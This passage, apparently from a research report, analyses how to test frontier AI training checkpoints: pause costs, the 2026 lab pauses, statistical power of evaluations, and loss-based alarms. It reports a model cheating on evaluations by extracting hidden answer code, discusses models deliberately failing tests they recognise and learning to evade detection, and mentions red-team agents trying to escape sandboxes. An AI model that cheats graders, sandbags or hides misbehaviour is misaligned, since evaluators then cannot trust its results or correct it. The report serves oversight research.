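| METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 10 days to first findings | 20% | $20 million |
| METR, GPT-5 | 22 days to first results | 44% | $44 million |
| Minimum that the EU code suggests for most risks | 20 business days, or 28 days | 56% | $56 million |

Release dates probably set the length of most of these tests, so more careful work might take longer. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluations, says that testers often need at least 20 business days to assess a substantially new system. A test of that length on the day-90 checkpoint would finish 18 days after the example run ends. Developers say less about how long their own tests take.

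### What a stop costs

Idle hardware costs the example run about 2 million dollars a day, so stopping for a seven-day test costs about 14 million. That is 140 times the computing cost of the hacking test priced earlier. A developer that stopped for ten seven-day tests would spend an extra 140 million dollars and finish on day 170 instead of day 100.

Delaying the product can cost more than the idle hardware. Suppose the new model would bring in an extra 5 billion dollars a year. Each week of delay then postpones about 96 million dollars of revenue, and the developer never recovers that money if a rival's next release ends the model's sales on the same date regardless of the delay. Stopping can also shrink a developer's lead over its rivals. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks American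 AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Five seven-day stops would use up more than a third of a three-month lead.

Other work can fill some of the idle time. The cluster can run the tests themselves, but even 2,000 attempts at once need only about a tenth of the chips. It can also anneal the checkpoint before the test, using the 14-hour side branch described earlier. That branch needs every chip, but during a stop the chips would otherwise be idle. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests that computing power freed by a slowdown could go to two larger uses, serving existing models to customers and safety research.

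If such work recovered 70% of the chips' value, a seven-day stop would waste about 4 million dollars instead of 14 million. Reaching 70% would take planning, because customers may not need 33,000 more GPUs at a week's notice. A developer with a second training run ready could avoid idle chips by switching to it during the test, but the first model would still be delayed.

Some of the work that replaces training also offsets part of the pause's effect. AI Futures Project notes that companies could generate training data before a pause to use after it, and that human researchers would keep making models more efficient.

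### Five ways to respond

Suppose the model crosses a capability threshold on day 48. The day-40 checkpoint passed its test, and the result for the day-50 checkpoint arrives on day 57.

| Response | While the test runs | If the result is bad | Hardware cost if the result is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | Staff halt the run | The run stays halted until safeguards are ready | $14 million |
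| Continue and roll back | Training goes on, and staff use new checkpoints | Staff withdraw everything after day 40 and retrain from there | None |
| Continue and lock | Training goes on, but only testers can open new checkpoints | The checkpoints stay locked until safeguards are ready | None |
| Slow down near an expected threshold | The run uses half its chips | Staff halt the run | $1 million a day while the slowdown lasts |
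| Stop only on a warning sign | Training goes on until a cheap check raises an alarm, then staff halt it and start a full test | The run stays halted until safeguards are ready | $14 million for each false alarm |

Stopping training and waiting for the test results keeps the model from getting stronger, but it doesn't protect the copy that already exists. From day 48 to day 57, the developer holds a dangerous model under ordinary security. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that merely storing such a model could be an unacceptable risk. Staff could also use the day-50 copy unless the developer forbids it.

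Whether a stop is worth the money depends on how likely the test is to give a bad result. If the chance is 2%, the developer would pay an average of 700 million dollars in idle hardware for each week of dangerous training prevented. If it is 30%, the developer would pay 47 million dollars. Routine stops throughout a run are therefore hard to justify on cost, but a stop close to a threshold may be reasonable because a bad result is more likely there.

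Continuing to train during a test, and rolling back if the result is bad, never wastes more hardware time than stopping. A developer might test its day-50 checkpoint, get a bad result on day 57 and return to day 40. If it kept training during the test, it loses 17 days of training, worth 34 million dollars. If it stopped, it loses ten days of training and seven idle days, also worth 34 million dollars. If the result is good, the developer that kept training loses no hardware time.

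Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint can't recover a stolen copy of the model or reverse what an agent has done on someone else's computers. It also works badly against a dangerous capability, because retraining with the same recipe will probably produce it again. The developer would have to change the training data or wait for better safeguards.

Rolling back makes more sense when a test finds a bad tendency, such as the cheating on graders described earlier. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes rolling back in response to signs of misalignment, and adds that staff would change plans if they kept failing in the same way. But repeated attempts weaken the test. If every attempt produces a misaligned model and the test misses one in ten of them, the chance that at least one of five attempts passes is 41%.

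**Continuing to train while new checkpoints stay locked** removes most of the risk from internal use, because staff use only older models that have been cleared. If a checkpoint is tested every ten days and results take seven days, the newest cleared checkpoint is between 7 and 17 days old. However, a thief who gets past the lock still gets the latest model, which is stronger than the one that would exist if training had stopped.

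During pretraining, locking saved files looks like the best default because it has so little downside. In reinforcement learning with tools, the copy in training runs code and takes actions of its own, which locking saved files doesn't stop. Of the five responses, only halting the run stops those actions while staff wait.

**Slowing down** to half speed means that only 3.5e24 FLOP of training happens during a seven-day test, or 7% of the compute used by day 50. The detection delay in days is unchanged, and the run takes twice as long to get through the risky stretch, which gives thieves more time. The developer must also guess where the threshold lies, and if the model crosses it earlier than expected, training will still be at full speed.

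According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that its tests of Astra could not rule out the Critical level, its highest, for hacking. The company said it would therefore slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, and it paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. A developer that waits for proof that its model has crossed a threshold would not have acted on this inconclusive result.

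**Stopping only on a warning sign** is the cheapest response when alarms are rare. As calculated earlier, daily checks with a 5% false-alarm rate would be expected to cause five needless stops, which together would take 35 days and cost 70 million dollars. At 1%, there would be about one needless stop. If the cheap check cannot detect a skill, the developer may not learn of it until the end of the run, because nothing else triggers a full test. OpenAI has committed to a broad version of this response, promising to slow or stop development or deployment of systems that it finds it cannot sufficiently safeguard.

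### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026, mainly to improve their safeguards. None of the pauses below was a routine halt to wait for a checkpoint's test result.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them as an intruder would and extend its monitoring. The announcement does not give the day the pause began. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.

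OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run paused for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). This comes closest to waiting for a test, because the company wanted more evidence of alignment before continuing. But the evidence came from smaller runs and evaluations, and the company was also setting new security requirements. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

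Reports disagree about when the September pause began. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start at 20 September, the date IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) gives for the incident that led to the pause. A news agency report by Jaspreet Singh dates the incident to 2 September, which is probably a mistake for the 20th, since a pause from that date would have lasted 29 days. According to IANS, OpenAI permanently ended the affected run before deciding on the wider pause, so many of its models may have stopped for less than 11 days.

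The September pause covered evaluations as well as training, so OpenAI can't have been waiting for ordinary test results. Instead, it tested its own defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and staff fixed the weaknesses the agents found (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). METR and Redwood Research said on 22 October that they had found several more vulnerabilities during an earlier pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

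OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. At the example run's prices, two weeks of idle hardware would cost $28 million and 11 days would cost $22 million. OpenAI's actual costs could be far from these figures, because it stopped only some of its work in August and hasn't published the size of its runs.

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic was delaying the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. He said the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if safety progress by January fell short, and that no specific security incident had prompted it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is moving technical staff to safety, security and alignment,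 and setting up computing systems that better protect model weights.

Amodei called six weeks substantial in such a close race. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, which suggests investors were unworried, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the stock at the close.

The same blog objects that outsiders can't check the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The author concedes that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock-market filing of 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. The filing makes the delay believable, but it doesn't show whether the work done in those weeks was sufficient.

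### A minimum testing period

Under a fixed waiting period, the developer would not decide for itself when a model is ready for staff. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (11 November 2026), annawang proposed that the law set a minimum wait before any internal use beyond safety testing. The wait would begin at 10 calendar days and might rise to 90, partly because some problems, such as those involving many agents or long tasks, take longer to appear.

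In the example run, staff would save the day-50 checkpoint and send an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the weights. Any change to the weights changes the hash, so the developer can't swap in another model later. Safety testing would follow, and staff could use the copy for other work from day 60. By then, the run would have used another 20% of compute. If the developer sent a hash every day, staff would always have access to a copy ten days old.

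The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. With the more efficient recipe described earlier, the new model overtakes its predecessor on day 20, so coverage would start soon afterwards. With a 90-day wait, staff could not use any covered checkpoint until after day 110, or the finished model until day 190. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to respond to a specific incident.

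Training would continue during testing. annawang considered a stricter version, in which the wait also blocks training of the next checkpoint, and rejected it for two reasons. The first is that, with a ten-day wait, every checkpoint submitted would halt the example run for ten days and cost 20 million dollars, so the developer would submit as few as it could. This argument is strong when the developer chooses the number of checkpoints, but much weaker if the law fixes it.

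The second reason is that a halt creates an "algorithmic overhang", in which researchers keep improving their methods while training is stopped, so the model improves faster once training resumes. This effect is small for short halts. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months, the rate Hillebrandt used, a ten-day halt adds about 2.6% to effective compute and a 90-day halt adds about 26%.

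The proposal has weaknesses too. A ten-day wait is shorter than several of the tests in the first table. METR needed 22 days to produce its first results on GPT-5, so under this rule staff could have been using such a model for 12 days before those results arrived. A wait also doesn't ensure good testing, because a developer could spend it on weak tests.

The rule also doesn't limit what a model does in training. annawang doesn't count further training of a checkpoint's own weights as internal use, so reinforcement learning with tools, the kind of work OpenAI halted in August and September, could continue. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that delaying public release is not enough if development and internal use continue. annawang's rule addresses internal use but not development, so by the end of a 90-day wait, the developer could have a much stronger model than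 the one it had just finished testing.

Enforcement is also difficult. A hash identifies the weights but not who ran them or why, and staff could describe ordinary research as safety testing. AI Futures Project's proposal for a longer wait, which would let companies use only models trained at least nine months earlier for AI research, has the same problem. Auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The group thinks auditors could manage this with practice. It would like to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies found ways to abuse them. Without the exemptions, the rule would slow some of the safety research it is meant to make time for.

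## How much can the score of a single checkpoint prove?

A waiting period protects people only if the test at the end of it is accurate. Every test score contains chance error, which is larger in smaller tests. With 40 tasks, a developer can reliably detect a rise in a model's success rate from near zero to 50%, but will usually miss a rise from 5% to 15%. Detecting the smaller rise takes about 140 tasks per checkpoint, and more if the tasks resemble one another or the developer tests many checkpoints.

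### Sampling error

Suppose a checkpoint succeeds at a certain kind of hacking task 10% of the time, and staff test it on 40 such tasks. It will solve four on average, but the actual number will vary between one and seven about 94% of the time, which gives scores from 2.5% to 17.5%. The usual measure of this spread is the standard error. For a success rate p and n independent tasks, it is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

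Here it is 4.7 percentage points. Because n is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

A score of zero only sets an upper limit on a model's true success rate. If that rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and with 40 tasks this falls to 5% when p is 7.2%. Testers who see no successes in 40 tasks can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 7%. This limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, so showing that a rate is below 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. In a note on the limits of its time horizons, METR (2026) similarly estimates that it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length to find the tasks that a model completes 99% of the time.

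The ten attempts that each model got at UK AISI's corporate network attack therefore leave its true success rate very uncertain. The rate could be as high as 26% for Claude Opus 4.6 (no successes), from 7% to 65% for the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview (3 successes), and from 26% to 88% for the newer checkpoint (6 successes).

### How many tasks it takes to see a change

A false alarm is a test result that signals a change when none has happened. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a change that has in fact happened. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and aim for 80% power. To tell a success rate p₁ at one checkpoint from p₂ at another, the number of tasks for each checkpoint is roughly

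n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For 5% against 15%, the formula gives 137, and a slightly more exact version, which the table uses, gives 140. Three of the table's rows are the 10-day changes calculated earlier for a steep skill, one that gains three units of log-odds with every doubling of effective compute.

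| True change between two tests | Tasks for each checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 5% to 8% (day 90 to day 100) | About 1,060 |
| 5% to 10% (day 50 to day 60) | About 435 |
| 5% to 15% | About 140 |
| 5% to 23% (day 20 to day 30) | About 57 |
| 5% to 50% | About 15 |

A 40-task test has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a real rise from 5% to 15%. The 200-task hacking test described earlier would have a 92% chance, even with a single attempt per task. Late in the run, though, even a steeply improving skill changes too little in 10 days for any affordable test to distinguish neighbouring checkpoints.

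The conventional 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power suit scientists, who worry most about claiming an effect that isn't there. A developer testing for dangerous skills has more reason to fear missing a real increase. If it looks only for rises in the score, about 110 tasks give the conventional error rates. The same 110 tasks would give 95% power if the developer accepted false alarms 20% of the time. That is probably the better choice if the developer would first respond to an alarm by testing again, but a bad one if it would respond by halting the run.

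### Repeated attempts, related tasks and pairing

The formula assumes independent tasks with one attempt each. Letting the model try each task ten times helps, but less than ten times as many tasks would. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language-model tests from a researcher at Anthropic, splits the error into two parts. One comes from which tasks the testers happened to choose, the other from the model's luck on each attempt, and repetition reduces only the second. In Miller's example, where the tasks' difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, K attempts per task multiply the variance (the square of the standard error) by

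(1 + 2/K) ÷ 3

Compared with one attempt per task, two attempts cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. Forty tasks with ten attempts each therefore give a score only as precise as 100 independent attempts would, even though the model makes 400.

The problem may be worse on real tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the model solves the mixed ones half the time, the same 400 attempts give as much information as about 57 independent ones. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of how models edit code, ran 13 repeats on each of 36 tasks, or 468 paired comparisons for each model. These gave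 as much information as 38 to 195 independent comparisons, depending on the model and the measure.

Related tasks cause the same problem. Ten hacking exercises built around one type of security hole are closer to one exercise than to ten. Miller measured the effect with Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The true standard error was three times what the simple formula gives, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

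If both checkpoints attempt the same tasks, staff can compare them task by task, which largely cancels out the luck of choosing hard or easy tasks. Which tasks are hard should vary even less between two checkpoints of one model than between two different models. At best, the later checkpoint solves everything the earlier one solved plus some more, and about 75 tasks are then enough to distinguish a 5% score from a 15% score.

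| Test design | Tasks per checkpoint to tell 5% from 15% |
|---|---|
| Independent tasks, one attempt each | 140 |
| Ten attempts each, difficulty spread as in Miller's example | 56 |
| Ten attempts each, difficulty split as METR saw with GPT-5 | 98 |
| One attempt each, in families of ten related tasks (correlation 0.3) | About 520 |
| One attempt each, same tasks for both checkpoints, best case | About 75 |

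The second and third rows use the spread of difficulty from models that succeed about half the time. The spread could differ at success rates of 5% to 15%, and developers can measure it from their own earlier tests.

A developer that wants to clear a checkpoint because it is no more capable than the last cleared one has to show that nothing has changed, which requires its own sample size. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calculated the sample sizes for models that engineers have shrunk to run more cheaply, which resemble the originals about as closely as one would expect of neighbouring checkpoints. Showing that a score had moved by less than two points in either direction took a median of 1,855 questions, and showing that it had moved by less than one point took 7,420. The number required depended on how many answers flipped between the two versions. For the two-point margin,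 GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, needed 749 questions, while the easier MMLU needed 2,164.

### Twenty tests give twenty chances of a false alarm

If a developer tests 20 checkpoints of a harmless model at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Tests that share tasks or models are not independent, which somewhat lowers the chance of at least one false alarm. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and compared every pair. At least one of the six comparisons gave a false alarm 19% of the time, compared with 26% for independent tests.

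The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. In the simulation, it reduced the false-alarm rate to 4%. With 20 checkpoints, each test must be significant at the 0.25% level. At that level, 140 tasks give only about 41% power to distinguish a 5% success rate from a 15% one, and restoring power to 80% takes about 270 tasks.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers two milder corrections. Holm's method ranks all the results and applies the full correction only to the strongest, and the Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the share of alarms that are false. Both need the complete set of results, and a developer on day 50 has only the first half, so they are better suited to reviewing a run after it ends.

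A retest is more practical. When a checkpoint triggers an alarm, staff test it again on a fresh set of tasks and act only if the alarm repeats. Two independent tests at the 5% level both give a false alarm once in 400 times, so the risk of a repeated false alarm over 20 checkpoints is about 5%, the same as with Bonferroni. If each test has 80% power, the two together detect a real change 64% of the time, compared with 41% for Bonferroni. The developer runs the extra tasks only after an alarm, but needs to have a second set available and has to wait for another evaluation before acting.

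All of these corrections assume that the 5% is accurate. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measured false alarms directly by training small models in which the skill in question could never form. An early-warning signal for induction heads gave no false alarms in 15 such runs. Howe then built an artificial language in which the warning sign was useful for other reasons, and the signal gave a false alarm in all 10 runs where the skill could not form. Combining two signals brought the number of false alarms back to zero. By the arithmetic above, zero false alarms in 10 runs is still consistent with a true rate of 26%, and no frontier developer could afford even ten spare runs. But the result suggests that a change in the training data can make an alarm unreliable even if it gave no false alarms on the previous data.

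### Stopping a test early

Testers are often tempted to check results as they arrive and stop once the answer seems clear. If they use an ordinary confidence interval, this amounts to testing many times. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) explains that such an interval is valid only for a number of questions fixed in advance. A sequential test stays valid when testers check results repeatedly.

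In the oldest version, staff keep a running ratio that starts at 1. To tell a 15% success rate from a 5% one, they multiply the ratio by 3 after every success (15% ÷ 5%) and by 0.89 after every failure (85% ÷ 95%). They raise the alarm if it reaches 20 and clear the checkpoint if it falls to 1/20. If the true rate is 5%, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often staff check it.

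A sequential test clears a model after 27 tasks if the model fails all of them, and flags it after about seven if it succeeds half the time. If the true success rate is 5% or 15%, the test takes roughly 50 tasks on average, compared with about 90 for a fixed-size test with the same error rates. Failed attempts at long tasks are the expensive ones, so stopping early could save a lot of money on a weak checkpoint. A developer who runs attempts in parallel to finish sooner saves less, because they all use their tokens before the first result arrives.

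Hsu and Shekhar do the same for the score itself. For every possible true score, they keep a running tally of the evidence against it, and rule that score out once its tally reaches 20. The remaining scores form a range that is valid at every moment. They also use earlier models' answers to predict which questions will be informative. In a training run, the day-40 results could help choose the questions for day 50. In some of their experiments, though, choosing questions at random worked better than more sophisticated rules.

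### Using all the checkpoints at once

Comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one ignores most of the data. If log-odds rise steadily with each doubling of compute, staff can fit one line through all the results so far and run one test of whether its slope is above zero, instead of 20 separate tests.

The example skill with a slope of 2 has a 5% success rate on day 50 and 28% on day 100. If staff test a checkpoint on 40 tasks every 10 days, the difference between days 90 and 100 is far too small to detect. But a line fitted to the first seven checkpoints estimates the slope with a standard error of about 0.8, and fitting all ten reduces that to 0.44, which makes the rise clear. This method assumes a steady rise, so a skill that appears between days 90 and 100 would change the fitted line only a little. Staff should therefore still look at the latest score by itself.

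Change-point detection looks for when results shift from one level to another. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a simple version that works during training. It takes logarithms of the same ratio as before, so each success adds 1.10 to a running total and each failure subtracts 0.11. Staff reset the total to zero whenever it falls below zero, so that a long harmless stretch doesn't hide a later rise. In this invented example, the alarm goes off when the total exceeds 4.2.

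| Day | Successes in 40 tasks | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 20 | 3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 30 | 2 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 40 | 5 | +1.6 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 6 | +2.8 | 4.4 (alarm) |

No two of these five scores differ significantly in an ordinary test at the 5% level. The sum reaches the alarm level because two fairly high scores in a row are unlikely if the true rate is 5%. This alarm level gives about a 5% chance of a false alarm over 20 checkpoints, and the sum detects a lasting rise to 15% within two checkpoints about 70% of the time. A Bonferroni-corrected comparison of two 40-task checkpoints would detect the same rise less than 10% of the time. This advantage depends on knowing the starting rate, so staff need good measurements of the early checkpoints.

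Researchers mostly use change-point methods in hindsight. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) applies CUSUM and related tools to saved checkpoints to find when a model begins to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. *The Ignition Index* (2026) uses the PELT algorithm on 19 Pythia checkpoints and requires at least three checkpoints in every stretch between changes. With tests every 10 days, a tester following that rule would confirm a change about three weeks after the first checkpoint that shows it.

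Working out when a change happened is less urgent than noticing it, and the usual methods are rough. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) takes the midpoint between the last checkpoint without a skill and the first with it. If tests are 10 days apart, that date can be wrong by five days. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits a line with two bends through all the checkpoints and takes the first bend. Howe first used the point where a model reached half its own best score, until one odd late value broke that definition. His later rule requires the model to reach a fixed level on two tests in a row. This is a sensible precaution for any capability threshold, but it adds a delay of one more interval.

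### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements of frontier models show how wide the uncertainty is in practice. METR's tests use about 230 tasks from about 80 families. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the curve it fits to each model's results:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. To find the uncertainty, a program repeatedly draws task families, tasks and attempts at random from the real results and refits the curve. The spread of the resulting estimates gives a 95% interval.

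| Model | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 h | 5 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts left out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
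| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 h | None given |

The interval for Opus 4.5 spans three and a half doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace, so two checkpoints 10 days apart would look identical. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the intervals suggest, because models tend to fail the same tasks (the pairing effect again). Even so, according to METR's note on limitations, it makes little sense to ask whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

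The intervals widen at the top because the suite has few long tasks and none over 30 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that one task more or less could have moved Opus 4.6's estimate from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. When METR left out the public tasks, the model's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning tasks that the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR considers all readings above 16 hours unreliable, and The Decoder reports that the old suite could still distinguish a much stronger model from the public ones but could not measure the gap. METR's November update added far longer tasks, according to Newsroom America.

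The fitted curve can also distort the result. When METR altered the Opus 4.6 data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance was strictly better. This happened because the curve no longer had to flatten to fit a few failures on easy tasks. Of the curves METR compared, the one that used the same steepness (β) for every model best predicted results on unseen tasks. This is a reason to estimate the steepness once from all the checkpoints in a series and let only the horizon vary.

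For GPT-5.6 Sol, the problem was cheating, which METR detected more often than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, so a developer that changed its rule between two checkpoints could see a very large jump in a model that had hardly changed.

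### Errors that more tasks don't cure

More tasks reduce chance error but not an error that pushes every result in the same direction. Suppose weak elicitation brings out only half of a model's ability, so that a true success rate of 15% appears as 7.5%. With 140 tasks, the standard error is 2.2 points and the typical total error is 7.8 points. Four times as many tasks would reduce the total error only to 7.6 points. The developer would do better to spend the money on elicitation, and to use the same elicitation for every checkpoint it compares.

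**Noise between neighbouring checkpoints** shrinks when scores are averaged over several checkpoints, but not when more tasks are run on one. The swings that Wen and colleagues found in OLMo 3 were far larger than any sampling error. As a milder, invented example, suppose a model's true success rate averages 10% but moves up and down by about 5 points from one checkpoint to the next. A 140-task test of one checkpoint has a total error of 5.6 points. Spreading the same number of tasks over three neighbouring checkpoints reduces it to 3.8 without using more tokens. The average is the right number for following a trend, but for security the best of the three checkpoints may matter more, because a thief could choose it.

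Saturated tests stop responding to improvement. Lee notes that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU contain errors, so no model can honestly score much above 93%, and frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. Tests of dangerous skills more often have the opposite problem, with scores stuck at zero. A model that fails all 40 tasks on day 30 and again on day 50 may have improved a lot in between. For estimating log-odds, a task that the model solves half the time provides about five times as much information as one it solves 5% of the time. Testers can therefore learn more by adding easier versions of the tasks, such as the same attack with hints or with the first half already done, and tracking the scores on those.

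Harder tasks keep scores from saturating at the top, but there tend to be few of them. METR (2026) based the capability testing in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained contest to speed up a training program. A handful of long tasks can reveal a lot about how a model works, but the sample is too small to estimate a success rate precisely.

The most awkward error arises when a model fails on purpose, because all of the formulas above assume that failures are accidental. If a model recognises a test and deliberately fails 90% of the tasks it could solve, a true success rate of 40% appears as 4%, and a thousand more tasks will only make the estimate of 4% more precise. While testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR observed substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment, though that isn't evidence that the model held back.

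Staff can quantify the comparison with earlier checkpoints suggested at the start if both checkpoints attempted the same tasks. If they are equally capable, each should solve about as many tasks that the other fails. Suppose the later checkpoint fails ten tasks that the earlier one solved, and solves only one that the earlier one failed. Equally capable checkpoints would produce a result that lopsided about 1% of the time. The later checkpoint may be holding back, but new refusals or skills weakened by post-training can also produce this result, so staff would have to read the transcripts and fine-tune the later checkpoint on the lost tasks to see how quickly the skill returns. The comparison won't detect holding back if the earlier checkpoint was doing it too.

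METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because developers who catch clumsy cheating would probably also catch worse misbehavior. It would worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehavior, because that model might have learned to evade detection. According to METR, ordinary pre-release tests can't settle whether such a model misbehaves less or hides it better, and evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

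## Can cheap measurements show when a full test is due?

Quick measurements can show when a full test is due for skills that the developer expects and knows how to test in an easier form. The developer takes a quick measurement at every checkpoint and runs a full evaluation when the result crosses a preset level. This fails when a skill improves but the measurement doesn't change. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about how often that happens with pretraining loss, the easiest measurement to take.

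### Testing in two stages

Suppose staff on the example run give every daily checkpoint the two cheap tests priced earlier, which cost about $2,500 a day and return results a day later. Suppose also that the tests wrongly flag a harmless checkpoint 1% of the time and, once the model has crossed a threshold, have a 50% chance of flagging it each day. After any flag, staff start the $100,000 hacking test, which takes five days.

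Over 100 days, the developer should expect about one real alarm and one false alarm. The daily checks cost $250,000 and the two full tests cost $200,000, for a total of $450,000, compared with $1 million for a full test every 10 days. Staff time falls proportionally more, from 60 person-weeks to 12. The average detection delay also falls, from 10 days to 7.5, made up of half a day until the next check, one day lost to misses, one day for the check and five days for the full test.

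All of this assumes that the checks can detect the skill. If they can't, nothing triggers the full test. To guard against this, the developer can also run a full test every 20 days, whatever the checks show. The average delay for a skill that the checks miss is then 15 days, so the combination beats a plain 10-day schedule only if the checks detect at least two thirds of the skills that matter. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of that share.

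The alarm level also has to allow for the time it takes to finish the full test. Suppose a skill becomes dangerous at a 20% success rate. Up to a day passes before the next check, and the check and the full test take six more days. From day 50 of training, those seven days add 0.19 of a doubling of compute. If the skill gains two units of log-odds per doubling, an alarm at 15% is early enough. If it gains nine, as the two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview might imply, the alarm would have to go off at about 4%, when the model would pass one or two tasks in a 40-task test.

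### OpenAI's loss figures

In a post for OpenAI on 22 November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the pretraining loss, which he calls log-perplexity, of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own codebase. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI saw what Pachocki calls transformative capabilities in hacking and mathematics in models below 0.8. The company had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before one with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results.

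These differences are small. GPT-3.5 had a perplexity of about 2.7, equivalent to choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens, compared with 2.5 for GPT-4 and 2.1 for the mathematics model. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear in advance which capabilities would appear at which loss. He expects more to appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and says that developers may not be testing for them today.

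A developer therefore has to set its alarm relative to models it has already tested, for instance to go off whenever the loss falls 0.02 below that of the last one tested, because it can't set the alarm at the loss where a danger begins.

Pachocki wants to use loss to set limits as well as to schedule tests. He proposes that developers commit not to cross common limits, based on loss and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he did not specify a first limit or a date.

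He lists four weaknesses himself:

- Developers use different test text and training data, so their figures are hard to compare.
- Loss doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out progress made after pretraining. Written reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its loss.
- Some text is inherently unpredictable, so loss has a floor, and nobody knows where it is.

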